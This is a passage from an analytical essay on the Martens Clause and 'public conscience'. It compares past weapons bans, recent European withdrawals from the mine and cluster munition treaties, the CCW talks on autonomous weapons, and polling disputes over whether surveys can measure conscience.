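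China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States did not join the Mine Ban Treaty. American governments said they still needed mines in Korea. Yet the United States largely behaved as if it had joined, as Abramson (2026) describes in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*. It produced no new mines, used them in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002, and transferred none until the Biden administration decided to supply Ukraine in 2024. The stigma may have influenced the United States even though the treaty did not bind it, but the country also rarely needed mines.

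### Cluster munitions

Cluster munitions open in the air and scatter bomblets, some of which fail to explode and remain dangerous. Israel's use of them in southern Lebanon in 2006 left hundreds of thousands of unexploded bomblets. When CCW members could not agree later that year to negotiate a ban, Norway started separate talks, and 107 states adopted a treaty in Dublin in May 2008.

The Cluster Munition Coalition, the main campaign group, relied on field surveys of unexploded bomblets and on survivors' testimony. The preamble to the Convention on Cluster Munitions repeats the Martens Clause and cites a "global call for an end to civilian suffering" as evidence of public conscience. The United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Pakistan did not join, nor did Finland, Poland, Estonia and Latvia, which all border Russia. The treaty also exempts some advanced weapons, namely munitions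 with fewer than ten bomblets, if each bomblet can detect and attack a single target and meets several other conditions.

### Nuclear weapons

In 1996 the International Court of Justice declined to find nuclear weapons unlawful in every circumstance. Campaigners and sympathetic governments later sought a treaty that would ban them outright. At conferences in Norway, Mexico and Austria in 2013 and 2014, they presented evidence of what a nuclear explosion would do to people and argued that relief agencies could not cope with the casualties. Survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki also spoke.

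On 7 July 2017, 122 states at the United Nations voted for a treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, with the Netherlands against and Singapore abstaining. Its preamble calls any use of nuclear weapons "abhorrent to the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience". This is the most direct condemnation in the four treaties, but the treaty has had the least effect on the states that own the weapon it bans. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the negotiations, and none has joined since. They are still resisting disarmament commitments and have increased spending on their arsenals, according to Yusupov (2026) in *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament*.

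### Other explanations for the bans

Crootof, drawing partly on similar work by Sean Watts, lists a dozen features that make a ban more likely to succeed, including the weapon being ineffective, other ways of doing the same job, and states being committed to regulation. Public concern is also on the list, so even a sceptical account gives it some role. Success may also depend on supporters leaving forums where one country can block an agreement. The four cases compare roughly as follows.

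| | Blinding lasers | Mines | Cluster munitions | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public attention | Low | High | Moderate | High for decades |
| Military value | Disputed | Moderate, high for some states | Moderate to high | Very high to their owners |
| Substitutes | Dazzling lasers, ordinary weapons | Anti-vehicle mines, mines fired by a soldier | Guided weapons, permitted advanced munitions | None for deterrence |
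| Leading states | Sweden | Canada and others | Norway and others | Austria, Mexico and others |
| Forum | CCW, by consensus | Separate talks | Separate talks | UN conference, by majority vote |
| Permanent Security Council members that joined | All five | Britain and France | Britain and France | None |

The strength of public feeling does not seem to decide which weapons bans succeed. People had marched against nuclear weapons for decades, while few outside specialist circles had heard of blinding lasers. Yet all five permanent members of the UN Security Council have accepted the ban on blinding lasers, and none has accepted the ban on nuclear weapons. Moral pressure may still have worked on a smaller scale, through the doctors, lawyers and legislators who persuaded officials in 1995, but that is different from pressure by the public as a whole.

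Military value would easily explain the nuclear result, since states do not give up a weapon they think guarantees their survival. This explanation is harder to apply to lasers. Peters, who worked as a consultant for Human Rights Watch, cites estimates that the United States had spent more than $400 million on them, and quotes military studies that called them "highly effective force multipliers". A campaigner has a reason to emphasise how much the Pentagon gave up, but an army doesn't usually sign a production contract for a weapon it considers useless. However, a US general admitted in 1994 that the spending had put only two systems into the field, both since dismantled.

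The lasers were also likely to become less valuable to rich countries as they spread. The ICRC expected a mass-produced blinding laser to cost about as much as a rifle, and the 1991 experts thought developed countries would keep their lead for 20 or 30 years at most. American marines, who relied on binoculars and other optical devices, would have been obvious targets. So the United States had a selfish reason to prefer that nobody have these weapons, even if they worked well.

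The availability of substitutes explains the cases better, though not perfectly. If it matters, we would expect states to accept a ban when they can achieve much the same result by other means. After blinding lasers were banned in 1995, armies could still use lasers to dazzle soldiers temporarily or to guide bombs towards them. The mine and cluster munition treaties also left alternatives available, whereas nuclear-armed states see no replacement for their deterrent. But the United States and Russia also had alternatives to mines, and neither joined the mine treaty.

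A few committed states led every one of these efforts. Their leadership helps explain why the treaties exist, but not why only some of them attracted the major powers. Sweden's persistence, for example, achieved little for two decades until the United States changed its position.

The choice of forum mostly affected how strict the treaties were. Where supporters could outvote or ignore objectors, as with mines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, they got strong treaties that some military powers did not join. All three treaties ban production and stockpiling as well as use. The laser negotiators stayed in a consensus forum and got a narrow text that the major powers accepted. Leaving a consensus forum is therefore not necessary for a ban, although it may be necessary for a strict one that powerful states oppose.

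None of these rival explanations makes conscience irrelevant. Armies can abandon a weapon they don't need without signing a treaty, so low military value does not explain why anyone wanted a ban or why states drew the line where they did. Protocol IV permits lasers that kill people but not lasers designed to blind them, a distinction that Crootof calls "morally bizarre". It makes much more sense as a response to a particular horror of blindness. The most likely explanation is that moral concern put these weapons on the agenda, and military interest largely determined which states accepted the bans. If so, a technology that powerful governments consider indispensable is more likely to follow the nuclear precedent than the laser one.

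### The European withdrawals

If military interest matters this much, we would expect states to leave weapons treaties when they feel more threatened, and since 2025 several have. Lithuania became the first country to leave the cluster munitions treaty on 6 March 2025, citing the threat from Russia and the weapon's usefulness for defence. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the mine treaty on 27 December 2025, according to the demining charity MAG. Finland followed on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February.

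In March 2025, the Polish and Baltic defence ministers recommended leaving the landmine treaty, arguing that security on NATO's eastern flank had "fundamentally deteriorated" since their countries joined the treaty, according to ABC News' *Poland and Baltic states recommend leaving antipersonnel land mine treaty*. Lithuania's foreign minister, Kęstutis Budrys, called Russia Europe's greatest long-term existential threat and said his country needed every available resource to defend itself, according to The Brussels Times' *Estonia and Lithuania withdraw from landmine treaty*. Finland also cited the increased danger from Russia. The five countries had joined the treaty between 2003 and 2012, when an invasion seemed much less likely.

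The treaty does not let a state withdraw during an armed conflict, so Ukraine, which was already at war, announced in July 2025 that it was "suspending" the treaty instead. The other parties rejected this in December because the treaty does not allow suspension either. They also expressed "regret" over the withdrawals, but New Zealand, speaking for itself and four Latin American countries, considered that wording too weak. On 2 December the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, lifted the geographic limits on American use of mines.

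The mine treaty still has about 160 parties, but its position is worse than two years ago. Finland, Lithuania and Poland have planned to produce mines again. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that at least 6,929 people were killed or injured in 2025, the highest annual total since 2020. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) reports that the cluster munitions treaty has 124 member countries and that civilian casualties are rising. The treaty's members held their third review conference in Laos in September 2026.

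The departing governments cited Russia as their reason for leaving, and did not argue that mines had become less cruel. This is a problem for the view that the mine ban rested mainly on conscience, because the harm a mine does to a child doesn't depend on who is across the border. A defender of that view could reply that moral judgements about war have always weighed suffering against military need, and that the invasion of Ukraine changed the need. They could add that the great majority of parties have stayed, but most of those parties don't border a hostile great power, so they give up little security by staying.

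MAG asked the Baltic states to keep upholding the treaty's norms voluntarily. Without the treaty, campaigners have to rely again on persuasion, and on whatever general rules of war still apply. The laser ban has held up better, but it has not been tested in the same way, because no government has publicly decided that it needs blinding lasers to survive.

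## Has the appeal to conscience worked against autonomous weapons?

Autonomous weapons are the first AI technology against which campaigners have made sustained use of the Martens Clause. After thirteen years of diplomacy, most governments say they want to negotiate rules, but no treaty exists. In November 2026, states meeting in Geneva could not agree that future rules should be legally binding. The appeal to conscience helped start the talks, but it has not persuaded the United States or Russia to accept a treaty.

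### The case made in 2018

The fullest version of the argument is a 2018 report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. It goes roughly as follows:

1. No treaty deals specifically with fully autonomous weapons, so the Martens Clause applies to them.
2. The clause requires states to assess such weapons by the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience.
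3. Opinion polls, expert statements and the positions of governments are evidence of what public conscience holds.
4. That evidence is strongly against the weapons.
5. States should therefore ban their development, production and use.

Human Rights Watch describes the rival legal readings of the clause and says that, at a minimum, it gives states factors to consider. It does not claim that the clause has already outlawed these weapons. Its argument is easier to accept than Judge Shahabuddeen's case against nuclear weapons because it doesn't depend on conscience being a source of law, but it is also easier to evade, since a government can consider the factors and build the weapon anyway. The United States came close to this position in 2015, when it told the CCW that the clause "is not a rule of international law that prohibits any particular weapon", but that humanity and conscience were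 still relevant to the moral discussion.

The 2018 report also appeals to the principles of humanity. It argues that machines feel no compassion and that their pre-programmed algorithms cope badly with the confusion of a battlefield. Better software could weaken the objection about algorithms, but not the objection about dignity. On this view, even a machine that never chose a wrong target would wrong the soldiers it killed, because it could not understand what a human life is worth.

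### Does existing law already cover these weapons?

The Martens Clause applies to "cases not covered" by treaties, and Human Rights Watch accepts that existing law covers autonomous weapons in general terms. The rules on distinction and on disproportionate harm to civilians apply whatever weapon an army uses. Russia relies on this point. Its delegate said at a September 2026 meeting that humanitarian law applies fully to weapons using AI, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia therefore saw no convincing argument for further restrictions.

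Whether the clause applies should probably depend on whether the general rules deal with the moral objection people are making. If any general rule were enough to exclude the clause, it would almost never apply, because the rule on distinction covers every attack in war. Requiring a specific rule to exclude it would make the clause apply to each new model of rifle.

Suppose an army releases a drone that reliably attacks only enemy soldiers, far from any civilians, and kills them no more painfully than a bullet would. The drone could satisfy the rules on distinction, proportionality and unnecessary suffering. Those rules leave a gap, because they don't address the objection that no human decided to kill these particular people. There is no such gap for a drone that cannot tell a soldier from a farmer, because existing law already forbids using weapons that cannot be aimed at lawful targets.

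The ICRC also thinks existing law is incomplete. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it asks states for prohibitions "additional and complementary" to humanitarian law, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The request would make little sense if the law already contained that ban.

Requests like this count against the view that public conscience has already made the weapons unlawful, because if it had, states would have less need of a treaty. Human Rights Watch replies that a specific treaty would remove doubt. That is a good reason to write one, but it implies that the weapons' legal status is still in doubt.

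### Whose conscience?

Human Rights Watch, following Theodor Meron, looks for public conscience in the opinions of the public and of governments. It cites polls in which majorities opposed autonomous weapons, but says polls alone are not enough, because a question's wording affects the answers and respondents may not be thinking morally. It gives more weight to experts, who have usually thought about the issue for longer.

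The list of experts includes more than 20 winners of the Nobel Peace Prize, over 160 religious leaders, the heads of 116 AI and robotics companies and more than 3,500 AI and robotics researchers. But people sign an open letter because they agree with it, so the signatures don't show how many of their colleagues disagreed.

The signatories also had different reasons. The researchers warned of an arms race, and the AI company DeepMind was particularly concerned about global stability. These are mostly predictions about consequences, although some people may also think starting an arms race is morally wrong. The religious leaders called the weapons "an affront to human dignity and to the sacredness of life", which is much closer to the meaning of conscience in the clause.

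The report's evidence is also not fully independent. Human Rights Watch co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2012 and was coordinating it when the report came out, yet the report cites the campaign's 75 member organisations as evidence of public conscience and quotes the director of Human Rights Watch's own arms division. A committee of technology specialists that gathered more than 270 expert signatures was another co-founder of the campaign, and two organisations involved in the Nobel laureates' letter sat on its steering committee.

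The report advises governments to object to the weapons on moral grounds "in order further to develop the existing public conscience". A government that followed this advice would help create the evidence that campaigners could then cite.

In its defence, Human Rights Watch discloses these links, and campaigners are members of the public too. Moral change usually has organisers, and nobody dismisses the judgement against slavery because abolitionists campaigned for it. But that judgement is persuasive because people far beyond the abolitionist movement came to share it, including people who stood to lose by it. By the same standard, the campaign's membership is weak evidence of public conscience, and a decision by an outsider with something to lose is better evidence. In a small example from 2014, Clearpath Robotics, a Canadian manufacturer, promised not to build autonomous weapons and to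 "value ethics over potential future revenue".

The evidence from governments has a different weakness. By April 2018, 26 states had called for a pre-emptive ban, and more than 100 wanted some kind of legally binding instrument. Almost every state that spoke at that month's talks wanted humans to keep control over the use of force. Human Rights Watch treated this support for human control as near-consensus for a ban, reasoning that requiring human control is "effectively equivalent" to banning weapons without it.

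Later events count heavily against that inference. In September 2026 Russia described human control as important for complying with the law, but said each state should decide what form it takes. The United States praised the wording on human judgement and control that experts had agreed. Neither country wanted a ban. Governments can easily endorse human control when nobody specifies how much of it they must keep.

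Russia's record is also a reason not to take governments' moral statements at face value. In 2013 it urged the UN Human Rights Council to pay attention to the weapons' "serious implications for societal foundations, including the negating of human life", but it is now among the firmest opponents of new rules.

### From disapproval to a ban

Public conscience might condemn autonomous weapons without requiring a complete ban. Human Rights Watch argues that regulation would not be enough. It says that an army that used the weapons only where there were no civilians would still violate the dignity of enemy soldiers, and that the weapons would probably spread to users who ignored the limits.

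The argument from dignity applies well to weapons that target people and badly to an automatic gun that shoots down missiles. The ICRC draws a similar line: it would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and allow others to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A bus carrying troops would not be a permitted target, because it might have gone back to carrying civilians by the time the weapon struck. The campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, also supports a combination of prohibitions and regulations. The moral evidence supports this position more readily than it supports the total ban proposed in 2018.

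The chance to ban autonomous weapons before they existed has probably gone. In 2018 Human Rights Watch wrote that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, and cited the ban on blinding lasers as a precedent for acting early. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) calls them "already a reality". According to Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), armies are now deploying them, including in Ukraine. Campaigners therefore have to persuade some armies to give up weapons they are using, which the laser campaign never had to do.

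### The talks in Geneva

International discussion of autonomous weapons began in 2013, when Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial killings, called for a moratorium on developing them and cited the Martens Clause as one legal basis. At the Human Rights Council that May, Ecuador said that leaving life-and-death decisions to machines would contravene public conscience.

The subject then moved to the CCW. Its members held informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016 and set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts at their 2016 review conference, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. States continued to appeal to conscience there. In April 2018, the African Group called it "inhumane, abhorrent, repugnant, and against public conscience" to let machines decide who lives or dies.

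Human Rights Watch hoped that states would finish negotiating a ban by the end of 2019, but opponents could block formal negotiations in the CCW. In 2023 the CCW's members compromised by asking the experts to formulate the elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". This let the experts discuss what the rules should be while states continued to disagree about whether they should be legally binding.

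The experts spent 30 days in formal meetings over the next three years and adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026. It defines lethal autonomous weapons, restates that humanitarian law applies to them, and contains provisions on human control, testing and accountability.

An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, repeated the Martens Clause almost word for word, including its reference to conscience, and asked states to ensure "due regard for ethical considerations" in the chain of command. The final report seems to omit the ethical wording, since Panama listed ethical considerations among the report's gaps.

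The Martens Clause probably survived. In the December draft it was the last of five general paragraphs between the definition of the weapons and the prohibitions. On the day before adoption, delegates were using numbering that still left room for exactly five paragraphs there. Opponents of the clause would have conceded little by keeping it, since the preamble to the CCW already contains it.

Austria complained that "a few delegations", which it did not name, had brought fundamental changes to the text at the last minute. Most objections in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript from the day before adoption, concern another deletion. The deleted paragraph had told states not to manufacture, acquire or transfer autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. Cuba was troubled by its loss, and Chile, New Zealand and the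 Philippines also regretted it.

That loss is more serious than losing the phrase about ethics. A commander can show "due regard" for ethics and then do almost anything, whereas a rule against acquiring a weapon would limit what a government buys. The ICRC had also asked for the ban on targeting people so that the text would do more than restate existing law. The experts' text may well mention public conscience, but its main prohibitions come from ordinary humanitarian law.

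### The vote and the review conference

A week after the experts adopted their report, states discussed what should happen next. Their positions differed as follows.

| State | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Austria | Negotiate a protocol, because another round of discussion would solve nothing |
| South Africa | Negotiate, but keep the talks inside the CCW |
| France | Open to negotiations, but willing to accept another mandate to reach consensus |
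| China | Agree on a mandate acceptable to everyone |
| India | Allow more time for discussion and avoid stigmatising new technology |
| United States | Continue expert work for several years, with more meetings |
| Russia | Continue discussion, with no new prohibitions or restrictions |

India's concern about stigma is understandable for a government that wants to keep its options open. Stigma is one of the main ways a moral campaign can influence states that never sign a treaty, and it may have influenced American policy on landmines.

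On 23 October, Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee at the review conference, proposed negotiating a draft protocol by 2028. Six days later, a UN General Assembly committee voted on a resolution asking the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems". Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that 163 states voted for it and nine abstained. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against it. A similar resolution received 156 votes in 2025.

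More than 90% of the states that voted supported the resolution, but it only mentions "an instrument", which could be a set of voluntary guidelines. It calls for negotiations and does not condemn the weapons. A government might vote for it out of moral conviction, or because it fears its neighbour's drones. Under Shahabuddeen's approach, the vote could count as evidence of public conscience, but less direct evidence than the General Assembly's 1983 condemnation of nuclear war.

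Support for binding rules was narrower. Midway through the review conference of 16–20 November, the Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98 states in favour (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). This is the campaign's own count, and some of those states may only be willing to accept a binding protocol, not press for one. The CCW has only 128 parties, so the difference between 98 and 163 is not the number of states that oppose binding rules.

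The conference agreed on a two-year mandate that leaves the legal force of any future instrument undecided. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had failed to agree on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules. Two more years of talks may still be useful, since negotiators can start from the experts' text. But the mandate postpones the question that divided states in 2023, and armies can keep deploying the weapons in the meantime.

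The appeal to conscience has so far failed to produce a treaty on autonomous weapons, though that is a narrow test. It has probably had more success in making governments feel obliged to discuss these weapons. As in the earlier weapons campaigns, military interest is the harder obstacle. Russia says it sees large advantages in autonomous weapons, and the war in Ukraine makes it hard to dismiss them as useless.

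Some supporters of a treaty now rely less on conscience themselves. In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC gave three reasons for banning autonomous weapons that target people:

- They could attack soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.
- Police forces might adopt them.
- Armed groups and criminals might acquire them.

Each reason would still apply if the public had no view. Bangladesh went further in the experts' last week of meetings, according to another transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). It wanted negotiations soon, but told the other delegations that arms control "is rarely an act of goodwill. It is a calculation of security."

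Moral language hasn't disappeared, though. On 25 August the heads of the UN and the ICRC warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", according to AsiaOne's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). They may have judged that the public responds better to moral language, while defence ministries respond better to security arguments.

Supporters could negotiate outside the CCW, as happened with landmines, but probably without Russia and the United States. South Africa and South Korea have warned against splitting the talks between forums, so even some states that want progress would be reluctant to join.

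### When a supplier sets the limits

While diplomats were debating a public rule, the American AI company Anthropic tried to impose its own restrictions. It supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon on terms that excluded fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused to drop the restrictions in February 2026, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

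Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that the company could not "in good conscience" agree to the Pentagon's demand. He objected to fully autonomous weapons because current AI models were too unreliable to control them. He did not argue that machines must never decide to kill, and he accepted that such weapons might eventually prove important for national defence. Building a more reliable model could therefore resolve his objection, but it would not satisfy Human Rights Watch.

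One company chose the restrictions, and they had force only because they were in its contract. The Pentagon remained free to buy a different model or build its own. The public had no part in setting the terms and no right to enforce them. A treaty would apply to every supplier in the countries that joined it, and to weapons that their armies built themselves.

A contract is faster to agree than a treaty because it needs the consent of two parties rather than 128. But a company can abandon its commitments. In 2018 Human Rights Watch cited Google's promise not to develop AI for weapons as evidence of public conscience, and Google dropped that promise in February 2025.

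## Can surveys measure public conscience?

Surveys can measure part of public conscience. In most polls on autonomous weapons, opponents outnumber supporters, and many opponents give moral reasons. But answers can change sharply with the facts a pollster supplies, and no poll has come close to covering the whole world.

### The Carpenter–Horowitz dispute

In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter tested Human Rights Watch's claim that the public opposed autonomous weapons. The polling company YouGov asked 1,000 Americans to rate their support or opposition on a five-point scale, then explain their answers in their own words. About 55% were opposed, according to Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka's *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2023). Soldiers and veterans opposed the weapons more than civilians did.

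Carpenter was more interested in respondents' reasons than the totals. Writing for the politics site Good Authority in 2014, she reported that three of the four most common themes among opponents were "humanity", "moral conscience" and "civilians". One respondent wrote, "Sometimes in war it is better to lose ground but save one's soul." Supporters mostly talked about protecting American troops or national security, and few mentioned foreign civilians. Carpenter concluded that researchers could measure the public conscience, and that Americans who thought about the weapons in moral terms mostly disliked them.

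Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, used a version of her question in an experiment published in 2016. Among people who received no extra information, 48% opposed the weapons, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure. Support was higher among people who read that the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives. Horowitz concluded that it was too early to argue that autonomous weapons violated the Martens Clause "because of public opposition".

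One of Carpenter's three objections, made on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, was that Horowitz had led his respondents. She argued that if you tell people a weapon works and saves lives, more of them will like it, but you learn little about what they thought before. She preferred to ask a plain question and then ask why. Horowitz replied that many people had no settled view, since they may never have thought about autonomous weapons and may form an opinion only when asked. He also doubted that any question was neutral. A pacifist who opposes all weapons will oppose autonomous ones too, and a plain question cannot distinguish that pacifist from someone who objects specifically to autonomy.

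Carpenter also objected that Horowitz had tested only how people responded to hearing about the weapons' advantages. He could have told some people that the robots might malfunction or kill civilians. Horowitz answered that Carpenter's survey had already found opposition, so he wanted to know whether hearing about the advantages could weaken it. This is a fair way to test how firmly opponents hold their view, but it doesn't test supporters. If supporters would have changed their minds just as easily on hearing about malfunctions, then opinion was weakly held on both sides, not just among opponents.

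Her remaining objection was that Horowitz had measured the conditions under which people set conscience aside, not conscience itself. She compared his experiment to polls about torture that begin with a ticking bomb. Some people approve of torture when asked to assume that it works, but they may still have a moral objection to it. In a later comment she accused him of asking people "to turn their consciences off long enough to answer your survey questions". Horowitz protested that he had never claimed to measure the public conscience. That is true of his experiment, but he drew a conclusion about the public conscience provision of the Martens Clause, so her objection still partly applies.

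Carpenter is right that counting supporters and opponents doesn't measure conscience. But her own method has a weakness, because somebody has to decide which reasons are moral. She classed the wish to save American soldiers as self-interest. It may be for a soldier's mother, but a stranger who wants fewer young people to die in a war is making a moral judgement. Opponents who worried that robots would kill civilians were partly making a prediction about technology. If the robots turned out to be more careful than soldiers, the same concern for civilians would be a reason to support using them.

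### What happens when people learn more

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka tested this possibility on 999 American adults in June 2022. Participants read about a UN-mandated force fighting Boko Haram, an insurgent group in Nigeria. The commander wants to strike a suspected training camp in a village and has two drones to choose from. A human pilot picks the target for one, and a computer program picks it for the other. The researchers randomly varied what people learned about the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents.

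Only 7% of people preferred the autonomous drone when they were told nothing about the risk. The odds of choosing it doubled when people learned that both drones were equally likely to make this mistake, and rose another tenfold when they learned that the piloted drone was modestly more likely to make it. These odds imply that support rose from 7% to roughly 13% and then to about 60%. A much bigger safety advantage had no significant further effect.

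Much of the initial opposition seems to have rested on an assumption that the autonomous drone would be less accurate. In a separate survey of 300 Americans, people who read the same story without any risk figures guessed that the autonomous drone would misidentify its target about 55% of the time, compared with 37% for the piloted one. But those who thought the risks were about equal still tended to prefer the human pilot, so expected errors can't be the whole explanation.

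The researchers also tested whether people object on grounds of dignity, which is central to Human Rights Watch's case. In another survey, of 1,037 Americans, 71% saw no difference in dignity between being killed by a piloted drone and being killed by an autonomous one. Yet 41% thought the autonomous killing was less ethical. Many people may share the campaigners' unease but not describe it in terms of dignity. When the researchers resurveyed 836 of the original participants, those who cared more about dignity were more likely to have chosen the human pilot. But dignity mattered much less to people who had learned that the autonomous drone was safer.

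These participants had to pick one of the drones and could not choose to call off the strike. They could also prefer one drone to the other without thinking it right to use it. The scenario may also have raised approval because the targets were terrorists. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, in *Mind over Metal* (2026), tested this last possibility in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China by describing the enemy as either a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, the choice of enemy made no significant difference. Information about risk affected people similarly in all four countries, although Chinese respondents were more supportive overall.

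People who change their minds may still have had a moral objection. In *Morally opposed?*, Horowitz and Maxey (2026) ask whether someone holds a view as a moral conviction, and whether the view is about the weapon itself or its results. Their earlier draft (2020) names four types of reaction, which fit these two questions roughly as follows. The examples are invented.

| | About the weapon itself | About its results |
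|---|---|---|
| **Moral conviction** | Moral instinct: a machine must never decide to kill | Moral outcome: acceptable only if fewer civilians die |
| **No moral conviction** | Technology sceptic: computers can't be trusted | Operational outcome: fine if it wins battles |

Horowitz and Maxey used two rounds of a large American election survey and found that moral conviction was common but that opponents differed in their reasoning. Some attitudes depended on results, especially the protection of civilians. Someone who drops an objection on learning that fewer civilians would die is still following their conscience, because they are applying the same moral principle to new facts, but dropping it because the weapon is cheap is harder to defend.

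A survey's headline figure can change greatly depending on whether it counts all opposition or only firm moral opposition. Suppose that 60% of people oppose a weapon, that 70% of those opponents give moral reasons, and that 80% of that group still object after hearing about the weapon's benefits. Then about 34% of people (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8) firmly oppose the weapon on moral grounds. From the same survey, a campaigner could truthfully report that most people oppose the weapon, and a defence ministry that only about a third have a firm moral objection to it.

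The ministry would also need to apply the same test to supporters. Suppose that 25% support the weapon, that 40% of them give moral reasons, and that half of those hold firm when they hear about its drawbacks. Firm moral support is then 5%. Opponents outnumbered supporters by a little over two to one in the raw figures, but firm moral opponents outnumber firm moral supporters by nearly seven to one. Opponents also lose their majority, since about 61% of people have no firm moral view either way. And some of the opponents who gave way may have done so because they learned that the weapon would spare civilians, so 34% could be an underestimate of how many people were following their consciences.

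### Nine countries, six uses

Most of these experiments took place in the United States. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in early 2026, 1,000 in each of nine countries. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("completely"). The questionnaire's list of measures later included a blunter statement, that machines should never make decisions about life and death without human control. The average scores in five of the countries were as follows.

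| | UK | US | Germany | Taiwan | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding supply routes in satellite images | 5.08 | 5.22 | 5.33 | 5.40 | 5.50 |
| Recommending evacuation routes | 4.94 | 5.15 | 5.10 | 5.33 | 5.47 |
| Controlling drones that jam communications | 4.71 | 4.99 | 4.91 | 5.36 | 5.52 |
| Identifying targets for air strikes | 4.67 | 4.85 | 4.92 | 5.38 | 5.41 |
| Suggesting attacks during combat | 4.45 | 4.83 | 4.80 | 5.28 | 5.40 |
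| Destroying enemy units without human intervention | 3.89 | 4.31 | 4.15 | 5.06 | 4.98 |
| *Agreement that machines should never decide on life and death without human control* | 6.13 | 6.05 | 6.17 | 5.71 | 5.49 |

In the other four countries, the autonomous system scored between 4.22 (Finland) and 4.87 (Spain). It was the least popular use in every country, which fits the campaigners' view that people care about human control over killing. But only the British average fell below 4, the midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale.

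The last two rows of the table are hard to reconcile. Germans agreed very strongly that a machine must never decide on life and death by itself, but they rated a system that does roughly this slightly above neutral. One possible explanation is that the question described a "defence system" that destroys "enemy units", and some people may have pictured it shooting down missiles or drones. They may also think that a human keeps control by switching the system on. And people tend to agree with high-sounding statements in surveys until they face a particular case. Campaigners and weapons manufacturers could therefore each find support in answers from the same respondents.

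Across all six uses, the best predictor of the scores was whether someone thought AI was good for society. Principled opposition to autonomous killing made almost no difference overall. It mattered for the autonomous system, but only about a quarter as much as enthusiasm for AI. A poll about a weapon may therefore partly measure how people feel about AI in general.

The share of respondents who said they could not assess any of the six uses ranged from 6.6% in China to 28.5% in France. People with a principled objection to autonomous killing were more likely to be in this group, so the averages in the table probably somewhat overstate public acceptance.

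### Sparrow's case against polls

The philosopher Rob Sparrow opposes autonomous weapons, but he doesn't think a poll can establish what public conscience requires. On an ICRC blog in 2017, he gave four reasons: nobody can poll the world, answers depend on wording, most people know too little about the weapons, and opinion can change quickly.

He considers the lack of a global sample the most important problem. If the Martens Clause refers to the conscience of humanity, the relevant public is everyone. The pollster Ipsos has run the widest polls on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (2021) reports that 62% of respondents in 28 countries opposed the weapons in December 2020, while 21% supported them and 17% were unsure. The survey, commissioned by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, covered many countries for a poll but left out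 most of the world's states.

Ipsos also uses online panels, which miss people without internet access. Its 2017 survey, *Three in Ten Americans Support Using Autonomous Weapons*, covered only people aged 18 to 64. Support was 29% among those under 35 and 18% among those aged 50 to 64, so leaving out older people may have made opposition look smaller than it was. Nobody knows whether including the missing countries would raise or lower opposition. Jungherr and colleagues point out that the nine countries in their own study include no active war zone, although people living in one are the most likely to encounter these weapons.

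Even if each country's sample is good, someone must decide how to combine the results. In the 2018 Ipsos poll *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, India was unusual in having more supporters than opponents. Ipsos interviewed 576 people there and 501 in Peru, although India has about 40 times Peru's population. The table below uses the percentages from that poll and rounded populations of 1.4 billion each for India and China, 130 million for Mexico and 34 million for Peru. The groups of countries were chosen to illustrate the problem.

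| | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| India | 50% | 37% |
| Mexico | 28% | 64% |
| Peru | 27% | 65% |
| China | 32% | 60% |
| **India, Mexico and Peru, countries equal** | 35% | 55% |
| **India, Mexico and Peru, by population** | 48% | 40% |
| **All four, countries equal** | 34% | 57% |
| **All four, by population** | 40% | 49% |

Opponents win easily if India, Mexico and Peru count equally, but supporters win if each person counts equally, because nine in ten people in the three countries are Indian. Adding China to the count of persons puts opponents ahead again. Treaties give each state one vote, which is a reason to count countries equally. But a conscience belongs to a person, and it is odd for a Peruvian's to count 40 times as much as an Indian's. Counting people equally, however, would let fewer than 1,600 interviews in two countries largely determine the estimate of what humanity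 thinks.

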